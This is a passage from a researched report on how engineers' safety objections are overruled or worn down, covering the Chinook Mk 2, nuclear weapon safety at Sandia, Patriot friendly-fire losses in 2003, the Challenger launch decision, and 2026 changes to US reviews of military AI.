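The ministry has been searching its archive and had recalled around 280 files by 10 July. It has asked the families to help identify relevant documents, and it planned to report to Parliament on 20 of their questions. In October, Chinook Justice Campaign's *Andy Burnham supported us before becoming PM* (2026) said that the ministry had not yet answered any of the campaign's 335 questions. The appeal also quotes the ministry's test pilots and engineers as having called the aircraft "positively dangerous". The families consider it proven that the aircraft was not airworthy. The documents they cite are strong evidence that specialists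 thought the helicopter unfit to fly, but they cannot show what happened in the cockpit.

### The campaign for safer nuclear bombs

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico design most of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, including the circuits that set them off. In the 1970s Bob Peurifoy, who ran weapon development there, became convinced that an accident could detonate some of the older bombs. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013), the best-known account of his campaign, tells the story mainly from the engineers' side. Schlosser interviewed Peurifoy at length for it.

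In a nuclear bomb, conventional explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium. To cause a nuclear explosion, electrical detonators must fire that explosive at several points at the same moment. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a Sandia engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Fire was another danger, because when insulation chars and solder melts, current can take paths that nobody designed.

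In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident be below one in a million for new weapons. Proving by test that a design met this limit would have meant burning three million bombs, so Sandia looked for a design that would be safe however a burning circuit behaved. Its engineers enclosed the parts needed for firing in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through "strong links", tough switches that close when they receive a particular pattern of pulses, which an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The barrier also encloses "weak links", parts that the bomb needs in order to explode and that fail at a lower temperature than the strong links. A fire should therefore disable the bomb before it can destroy the strong links.

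The first weapon with the full system entered service in 1977, but thousands of older weapons still lacked it. In November 1974, Peurifoy had drafted a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was then responsible for producing nuclear weapons. His superior, Glenn Fowler, signed it. They warned that older bombs carried by aircraft did not meet modern safety standards and urged the government to modify or retire them.

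In Schlosser's account, the Pentagon and the Air Force responded to Sandia's warnings by commissioning studies, making partial changes and putting off the rest. No official seems to have told Sandia that it was wrong. They preferred to spend money on new weapons, and expected to retire many of the old ones anyway. Some officers also feared that more safety devices would make a bomb less likely to work in a war. This fear was technically sound, because every extra switch is another part that can fail. Peurifoy replied that the new system could meet the requirements for both safety and reliability, and weapons that had it were already in service.

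In September 1980, while the older weapons were still on alert, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at an air base in North Dakota. A strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

The engineers eventually got help from Congress. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to examine the safety of the arsenal. That June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the Air Force to remove the SRAM-A, a short-range missile and one of the weapons that most worried Sandia, from bombers on alert. The Drell panel reported in December. It found that 13 years after Sandia introduced its modern protection, only about half of the weapons in the stockpile had it, and recommended that all of them should. The panel also questioned the Navy's Trident II missile, in which the warheads sit close around a rocket motor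 whose propellant can detonate. The Navy had chosen that propellant to increase the missile's range.

No US nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, but this does not establish that the risk during the Air Force's delay was small. If, for example, the older weapons together had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accidental nuclear explosion each year, the chance of getting through 16 years without one would still have been more than 98 per cent. How dangerous the weapons were remains a matter of engineering judgement.

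### The locks that the military did not want

Civilians overruled commanders to make nuclear weapons safer by adding locks. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found US bombs on allied aircraft, with very little to stop an allied pilot from taking off with one. Sandia had been developing a lock that would keep a bomb from working until someone entered a code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for US nuclear weapons in Europe.

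Many officers objected that a lock might jam, or that the code might not reach the crew in the few minutes before an enemy strike destroyed the weapon. Their objection was also about reliability, but they feared the weapon would fail to fire, whereas Peurifoy feared it would explode by accident. Kennedy accepted the risk that a weapon might not work when ordered to reduce the risk that somebody would use one without authority.

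A civilian order to install a safeguard may not be enough if the military controls how it works from day to day. Bruce Blair, a launch officer for Minuteman nuclear missiles in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the missiles' launch codes to eight zeros. He said the codes stayed that way until 1977 because the command cared more about launching quickly than about preventing unauthorised launches. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that no Minuteman had ever had such a code. Blair's claim rests heavily on his own recollection, and the denial comes from the organisation he accused. If he was right, the Air Force installed the locks as ordered but made them almost useless, much as Lavender's reviewers kept human approval but gave it only a few seconds.

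### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

Patriot is an air-defence system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Its computers sort the objects its radar detects and show them to operators as icons on a screen. It also sends coded signals that prompt aircraft to identify themselves as friendly, as MIT Technology Review explains. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

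During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three aircrew died. Two were the Tornado's crew, and the third was the Navy pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

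The Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot classified one of the two friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile. Restricting an automated weapon to missiles therefore does not protect a pilot whose aircraft the software mistakes for a missile. Current US policy exempts many defensive weapons of this kind from senior review.

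The Patriot batteries worked largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired only nine missiles at the areas they defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Patriot rarely made mistakes, but it was still dangerous to its own side because real targets were so rare, as they are for the software that looks for combatants in a town. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The error rate for each radar observation must have been even lower, since the Defense Science Board thought that the batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Yet Patriot fired at only nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friends. A report from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable.

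Several weaknesses combined to cause the loss of the Tornado. The RAF published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's own IFF equipment was apparently not working, so Patriot received no friendly reply. The battery had deployed before all its equipment arrived, and its communications gear was still on the way from the United States, which made it hard to check with anyone else. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

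Other batteries could be isolated too. The Defense Science Board found that the air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Even its link to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

Training made operators less likely to question what the screen showed. According to a July 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for 12 years trained Patriot's control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had withered. The Defense Science Board says the Army also trained operators to trust the software.

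John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since its early years, studied the crews' performance after the deaths. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blames the way the Army combined people and automation. It gave most of the work to the computer and left the operators to supervise it, which people do badly when almost nothing goes wrong. It then trained them in fast, fixed drills instead of teaching them how the software could fail. He argues that operators who seldom make decisions will not be able to make good ones in an emergency.

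Hawley also writes that testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft long before the war, and that neither software changes nor training had solved the problem. The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that IFF's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", because it had shown up in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it.

The evidence suggests that the Army left known faults in place. One likely reason is that IFF depends on equipment in aircraft as well as on the ground, so no single programme had to solve the problem. None of these accounts describes an engineer who asked the Army to keep Patriot out of the war and was overruled, though the board's full report is classified and may name one. The current US safety standard requires renewed risk acceptance in such cases. That might not have changed the decision to deploy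 Patriot, but a named official would have had to make the decision knowingly.

The argument for sending Patriot to Iraq was serious. Patriot engaged all nine of the missiles, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Commanders also feared that Iraqi missiles would carry chemical warheads, and troops would have been exposed to them if the batteries had stayed home. But the Army could have done more to protect friendly aircraft without giving up that defense. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators. The corridors, at least, would not have required new software.

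### How the cases compare

The records differ most in how clearly they identify a decision and the person who made it.

| | Chinook Mk 2 | US nuclear weapons | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | In 1993 test engineers could not verify the engine software or support the release | From 1974 Sandia engineers asked for changes to older bombs | Exercises showed that IFF performed poorly, and testers saw misclassified aircraft |
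| Who set it aside | The Controller Aircraft, then the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff | The Pentagon and the Air Force, by delay | Nobody identified |
| Reason | Probably a shortage of helicopters | Cost, planned retirements and fear that weapons would not work | None recorded; the fix never won enough support |
| Result | In service with restrictions; 29 people died in a crash whose cause is unknown | No accidental nuclear explosion; about half the stockpile still lacked the protection in 1990 | Two allied aircraft lost and three aircrew dead |
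| Still in dispute | Whether the helicopter was airworthy, and who saw the warning on the day of the crash | How likely an accidental explosion was, and whether launch codes were all zeros | Whether anyone pressed for a fix and met a refusal |
| Kind of case | Recorded objection, overruled | Recorded objection, postponed for years | Known faults, left in place |

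## How does pressure turn a safety objection into consent?

The officials who released the Chinook in 1993 overruled their engineers, whose objection stayed on file. The engineers' own employer can also withdraw an objection before it reaches the official who decides. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning, but before midnight it advised NASA to go ahead.

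NASA is a civilian agency and the country was not at war, so its managers did not face some of the pressures of a military programme. But few military decisions are as well documented as this one. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) questioned the main participants within weeks, and they mostly agreed about what people had said the night before the launch, but not about what those people had meant.

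### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary. The primary ring had to press into the gap within a fraction of a second of ignition, before the joint flexed and hot gas got past. Cold rubber is stiffer, so it takes longer to move into place. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

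The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past the primary ring on both boosters and left jet-black soot. Boisjoly recalled in *Telecon Meeting* that inspecting those boosters drove him to oppose the launch.

Thiokol's engineers presented their case by telephone to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and to the launch site in Florida. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

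George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, thought the data did not change the existing case for flying. He also complained, perhaps only to colleagues in Florida, that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule, and that NASA might have to wait until April. Someone pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also left soot. When the others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back.

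NASA's criticism had some substance. Its officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Thiokol's staff had rushed to prepare the charts and had not checked them together, and some contained errors that undercut the argument. A good reviewer should point out such errors, but they were not evidence that the seals would work in the cold.

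Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, but the private discussion lasted about 30. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without asking the engineers again.

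The managers did have a technical argument. In earlier tests, Thiokol had cut large pieces out of O-rings and found that they still sealed, so the managers reasoned that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far. If the primary ring failed anyway, they expected the secondary one to hold. But the engineers mainly worried that a cold ring would move too late, and the tests on cut rings did not measure that.

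Back on the line, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. People at the other sites could not tell that Thiokol's engineers still objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, kept arguing after the call. His listeners told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his views "in advisory capacity". The launch director and the two most senior shuttle officials never heard about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

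Each approval depended on someone else's. Hardy would not have launched without Thiokol's agreement, Thiokol's managers gave it after hearing Marshall's reasoning, and Kilminster's signature reassured Marshall's director. An investigator who suspects the same process in a weapons programme should compare the dates of the test results with the dates of the recommendations. A recommendation that changes after a call from the customer, without relevant new test results, is a sign of pressure.

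### Who has to prove what

NASA normally expected a contractor to prove that its equipment was ready to fly, but that evening Thiokol's staff were trying to prove that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund told the Presidential Commission. He said it took him several days to realise that the roles had switched.

Changing who must prove what can reverse a decision without changing any of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NASA would accept a one-in-100 chance of losing the shuttle, and that the engineers can only say that the chance lies somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in five. If the people who want to launch must prove that it is safe, they fail, because the true figure could be one in five. If the people who object must prove that it is dangerous, they fail too, because it could be one in 1,000. In general, if *L* and *U* are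 the lowest and highest plausible chances of failure and *t* is the highest acceptable one, then

- a launch needs *U* < *t* when its supporters must prove safety;
- a halt needs *L* > *t* when its opponents must prove danger.

Whenever *t* lies between *L* and *U*, the burden of proof alone decides the outcome. Less testing widens the gap between *L* and *U*, so a programme that places the burden on objectors benefits from skipping tests. A risk that engineers call "unquantifiable", as the Chinook's engineers did, then becomes a reason to proceed.

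The shuttle engineers could have made a stronger case by charting the earlier flights that returned without damage, which nobody did. Participants in the discussion compared two launches with soot, one cold and one warm, which made temperature look irrelevant. But all four launches with O-rings at 63°F or colder had returned with damaged rings, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was well under one per cent.

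A few hours later, a second contractor, Rockwell, had similar trouble. Rockwell had built the shuttle's orbiter and worried that ice on the launch pad might strike it. One of its vice presidents told NASA that the company could not assure it that the launch was safe. Arnold Aldrich, who led the meeting, did not take this as a request to stop. The Presidential Commission called Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it also thought NASA appeared to want proof of danger instead of proof of safety. The ice did not cause the accident, but the exchange shows how easily a manager can take an engineer's careful statement of uncertainty as permission.

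An outsider can tell who bears the burden of proof in a programme by looking at what happens when a test is missing. The burden is on the system's supporters if deployment is delayed, and on the objectors if it goes ahead.

### How damage became normal

By January 1986 NASA and Thiokol had been accepting damaged seals for years. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents to describe how this happened. She calls the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly see evidence that something is wrong and each time find a reason to treat it as acceptable.

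The engineers had not predicted this damage in flight. When it appeared, they treated it as an increased risk, looked for a cause, fixed what they found and calculated how much damage the joint could tolerate. The next few flights often showed no damage. When worse damage appeared, the engineers judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Every step looked reasonable, and both engineers and managers took part. On the last evening, Boisjoly argued against extending a case for flying that his own team had helped to build.

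Vaughan gives two reasons why the belief lasted. First, staff worked under cost and schedule pressure, and following every procedure assured them that their conclusions were right. Second, the shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers had to rely on what the specialists told them. She calls this "structural secrecy". It can arise without anyone hiding anything, because dividing the work in a large organisation also divides the knowledge.

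In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the seals. This constraint could have interrupted the process, but the booster manager waived it for six flights in a row, and the senior officials did not know it existed. The booster project had also stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight no longer included it.

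Similar reclassifications are worth looking for in other cases. If a fault gets a milder label while the equipment stays the same, and no new test explains the change, people have probably become used to the fault. The Army may have become used to Patriot's trouble recognising friendly aircraft in the same way, but the published accounts do not describe its reasoning in enough detail to tell.

### Drift under cost and workload

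Practice can also become more dangerous when nobody reconsiders a particular fault. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained this with a diagram based on decades of research into industrial accidents. In the diagram, an organisation works within three boundaries. It runs out of money if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and loses control of something dangerous if it crosses the third.

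Managers push the work away from the first boundary by asking for efficiency, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both move it towards the third. People constantly try small variations and tend to keep those that save money or effort, because the saving is obvious and the lost safety margin usually isn't. Safety campaigns counter this pressure, but they have to be continuous.

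One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in different parts of the operation had made choices that suited their own part, such as what equipment to add, how many passengers and how much lorry cargo to carry, and how to schedule and dock the ferry. None of them could see how their choices would combine. An investigator who looked only for the last person to make a mistake would have missed most of the causes.

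In Vaughan's account, people come to believe that a danger is acceptable. Rasmussen's model requires only that people save time. It fits the way checks on the names Lavender proposed shrank, by one officer's account, to a few seconds each, because this could happen without anyone deciding that the list had become more reliable.

Drift of this kind should show up during ordinary, accident-free work as a steady trend, such as shorter reviews, more waivers or fewer rejected proposals. It is harder to measure in software. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that frequent redesign can make a monitoring scheme obsolete before the rare failure it was meant to predict. He adds that when the signals are shares of a total, common statistical methods can mistake a harmless trade-off for growing risk. For instance, staff may spend a smaller share of their time on checking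 only because they have taken on other work.

### Did the managers know what they were risking?

Many people suspected a simpler explanation, that NASA's managers understood the danger and accepted it to keep to the schedule. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves, so delays were expensive. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the disaster had first looked to her, too, like typical misconduct by calculating managers.

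Evidence of schedule pressure, such as Mulloy's remark about April, cannot settle whether the managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule, because both explanations include that pressure. They differ about what the managers believed. A memo in which a manager privately expected the seals to fail would support a knowing trade, but Vaughan found no sign of such knowledge in the archive. She concluded that the supposed rule violations had followed NASA's rules. According to her, all but one of the contractor's engineers ended the call expecting further damage but not a catastrophe. Managers would also have had little to gain by knowingly risking the shuttle, since losing it would disrupt the schedule far more than waiting for a warmer day.

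The Presidential Commission found that NASA had minimised the joint problems in briefings and reports to management even as the problems grew. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, records the commission's view that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

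Vaughan's point about the rules is also weaker than it looks. Aldrich testified that the programme required staff to bring critical problems to him. Marshall's managers complied with that rule only if the seals were not a critical problem. The engineers disputed that, but the managers who wanted to launch made the judgment.

Her account still explains the earlier flights better. Many people reviewed them, and a secret shared so widely would probably have left some trace. The commission's finding about the customer is convincing for the last evening, but it could be true even if nobody at Thiokol expected a disaster. Managers who want to please a customer can talk themselves into believing that the equipment will work. Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him, while Lund said they made him wonder what he had missed.

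### Obeying a person and trusting a machine

Experiments suggest how readily people yield to pressure. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter at Yale University told 40 men to give a stranger electric shocks for wrong answers, each 15 volts stronger than the last. The shocks were fake, but the stranger pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, and only four of the 40 real participants continued to the end.

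The second result may matter more for engineers. Two people at Thiokol objected openly during the private discussion, but their colleagues stayed quiet and NASA's staff could not hear the discussion. Milgram's participants, however, had no expertise to set against the experimenter's and no job to lose, and some may have guessed that the shocks were fake. We therefore cannot use his numbers to predict how many engineers would sign a form.

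Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied deference to computers in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although other instruments showed that it was wrong.

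The laboratory subjects were students, and nobody would have died from their mistakes. Trained officers might be more careful when the stakes are real. But the students had other instruments to check, while Lavender's hurried reviewers had little else to go on. An army could measure the effect directly by putting known false targets into an exercise and counting how many its officers approve.

### What war and defence contracts add

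NASA would have lost money and prestige if it had waited for warmer weather to launch Challenger, while delay in a war can lead to deaths. Some safety objections should therefore be overruled, and a commander who sends an imperfect system to the front may be right to do so. But several features of military work can defeat an objection whether or not it is sound.

Secrecy can prevent engineers from objecting to how their work is used. In an ordinary company, an engineer may not learn how customers use a product, but in a classified programme, telling the engineer may be a crime. An engineer who knew Maven only as a tool for video analysts could not object to its use in planning strikes, yet their approval would later look like consent to that use. Comparing the tasks in the test plan with those in the operational orders would reveal the mismatch, but only someone cleared to read both can do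 this.

Engineers are also in a weaker position to object when the customer can replace their company. Thiokol was the only company making the boosters, and its managers feared that NASA would bring in a competitor if they held back the flight, according to a teaching case from the Online Ethics Center. The same fear can affect a software company, as the Pentagon's threat to replace Anthropic suggests. When Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over part of the work. A manager can therefore truthfully tell an engineer that refusing will not keep the system out of use. But a refusal may still cause delay or make the next supplier more careful. Internal records that discuss contract renewal alongside a safety finding would be good evidence of this pressure.

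Dependence on a system grows after it enters service. Before that, officials can compare it with the older method it would replace. A few years later, the older equipment may be gone and the people who used it may have moved on, so withdrawing the system would itself be dangerous. The RAF's shortage of helicopters put the Chinook's engineers in roughly this position, and an engineer who wanted Maven switched off during the campaign against Iran would have faced it too. By then the safety objection is no less accurate, but it is harder to act on. An exercise without the system would show how far the dependence has gone, and being afraid to run one would also be a sign of dependence.

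Small extensions can take a system far from what anyone approved. Suppose reviewers compare each new version with the one before and reject any change that raises the risk by more than 20 per cent. Ten changes of 20 per cent each would raise the risk to 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about six times, its original level without any reviewer breaking the rule. Maven expanded in similar steps, from marking objects in video to placing them on a planner's map and then to recommending targets.

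The US requires a new senior review when an autonomous weapon changes substantially, which partly guards against this, but somebody must first notice how far the weapon has changed. The programme would need to keep the original list of tasks and targets and compare every later version with both that list and the previous version.

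## How have US safety reviews of military AI changed since 2025?

Noticing when a weapon has drifted from what officials approved takes staff and time, and the Pentagon has been reducing both. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had left Central Command's civilian-harm team with one person by the time of the Minab strike. In 2026 the Pentagon also proposed cutting its operational test office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

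The test office sits outside the weapons programmes, so its staff are not responsible for meeting a programme's schedule. They cannot veto a weapon, and Congress may give them more money than the Pentagon requested. But a smaller office can observe fewer trials, which leaves engineers inside a programme with fewer outsiders who might confirm their doubts with measurements. With less testing, more engineers will be in the position Boisjoly was in before the Challenger launch, when he had a sound concern but no data to quantify it.

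The rules also changed during 2026. Most of the new documents shorten reviews or make requests harder to refuse, though a few add checks.

### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race and told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy, a six-page memo (Department of War, 2026), does not define "alignment", which AI researchers usually use to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

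Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers", and his list of areas includes "test and evaluation and certification". He may have meant that the tests themselves are blockers, or that officials should remove whatever slows the tests down. He also wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He did not exempt safety requirements, and much of the safety system is not set by statute, including the hazard ratings and Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. The board probably cannot waive the directive's senior review, because the directive reserves that power for the Deputy Secretary. The under secretary who runs the board is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development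 begins.

A waiver can weaken an objection more than risk acceptance does. If a programme has no time to analyse the code of software whose failure could kill someone, the safety standard requires the programme to record a high risk and a senior official to sign for it. If the board waived that part of the standard, nobody would have to record the risk or sign for it.

The strategy also sets a pace that testers may not be able to match. Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If a developer releases a model every two months and a thorough test takes three, testers will finish testing one model just as its successor is due in service. Hegseth asked the department to measure how fast it deploys AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions, but he did not ask for a count of errors or near misses.

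He also told the department's cost assessors to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. That gives commanders a financial reason to avoid the exercises that would reveal how much a unit depends on its software.

Hegseth gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He also wanted models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. A supplier that signs such a contract can still object that a use is illegal, but it can no longer rely on the contract to stop a lawful use for which it thinks its model is too unreliable. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over this issue.

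There is a reasonable case for this haste. Commercial models improve quickly, so an army that spends a year approving one may end up using a less reliable model than the one its staff have on their phones. Rivals are also developing military AI, and soldiers may die without a tool that was nearly ready. But Hegseth applied a single judgement about risk to very different systems, from a chatbot service for three million staff to AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A mistake in an office summary usually wastes an hour of somebody's time, so fast deployment makes sense there. Hegseth offered no evidence that the same trade-off holds for software that helps to choose targets.

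### The targeting doctrine approved in April

In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack, but did not announce it. The document is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018. Public knowledge of the new edition comes from Bloomberg reporters who reviewed it. NDTV carried their report.

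The passage on AI that starts an action while a human monitors it is in a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter also includes a forecast that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The forecast does not authorise any weapon.

The doctrine also contains warnings that a safety engineer could cite. Commanders must take care not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and they remain responsible for obeying the law of war. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but supplies none. It also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole document to Hegseth's strategy.

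A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing current practice and the chapter describes the future, so the two do not contradict each other. But "critical" leaves room for other decisions to be made without a human. Manson's report of two secret autonomous targeting systems is also hard to reconcile with the official's statement, unless the Pentagon has built them but not used them.

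Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could prevent some mistakes. For instance, software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. Such a check might have saved the school in Minab without giving the software authority to start a strike.

### The June memorandum and the missing directive

On 5 June President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year, which is sensible for a policy on fast-changing technology. But Trump gave no instruction on the main questions about autonomous weapons, such as how much human judgement the use of force requires or whether the weapons may select people as targets. Crowell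 & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests that the order could signal a major change in policy.

The deadline passed on 3 September. Later that month The Washington Post reported that officials were still revising the text, according to a summary in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. No revised version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public version. It allows the Pentagon, after a senior review, to approve autonomous weapons that attack people.

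If the Pentagon's next edition omitted the word "materiel" from the exemption for supervised defensive weapons, an automatic gun that guards a base by shooting people could enter service without the three senior approvals.

Outside experts have asked for changes in the other direction. Tan wants tighter definitions that take more account of different kinds of target groups. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, even though it carries no explosive. If the Pentagon agreed, systems like Maven might need the senior review that they now seem to escape.

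Trump's memorandum also adds some testing requirements. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines each term; "controllability", for example, means being able to monitor and correct a system. Officials had 120 days to send the White House standard methods for testing AI in national security. An engineer could cite these obligations when a programme tries to skip a test.

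Engineers at AI companies have lost more influence. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The reason is that soldiers could die if a supplier switched off their software during an operation. But the rule also applies when a company's engineers find that their model sometimes reverses two digits in a map reference. They can warn the customer, but their company can't suspend the model while they fix it. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

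Pentagon officials have tightened at least one rule since 2025. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. A person must now review and approve any change that AI writes to safety-critical software, and developers must record which models they used. The instruction covers how software is written, so it does not limit what a finished system may attack.

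### What a statute would change

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write much of the existing policy into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would codify the senior review and require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A new database would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which Hegseth's strategy does not require anyone to count.

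Writing the review into law would put it clearly beyond the Barrier Removal Board's reach, and could also stop a secretary from removing it by rewriting the directive. The Arms Control Association notes, however, that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee's draft also relies on the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut, to ensure that systems work against adaptive enemies.

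### What happens when an official refuses a counter-drone weapon

The clearest change for objectors concerns weapons that bring down drones. Hegseth signed a memorandum on them on 28 September because unknown drones had been flying over US bases, sometimes in coordinated groups, and he thought approvals were taking too long. The department announced the memorandum on 2 October. Refusals to approve these weapons now go to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to coordinate its defences against drones.

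In a release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the department tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh that risk alongside the risk of using the weapon. The table shows what happens when someone requests approval.

| Situation | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A service has already reviewed the same system, configuration and use | It does not repeat the weapons safety review unless a material change creates a new risk |
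| Tests indicate a low or manageable risk, but the paperwork is incomplete | The official gives an interim, conditional or time-limited approval |
| Lawyers have the information they need | They generally finish their review within 10 days |
| The official refuses | The official signs an explanation and sends it to the task force |
| The official does not act within 30 days | The person who asked notifies Hegseth's office |

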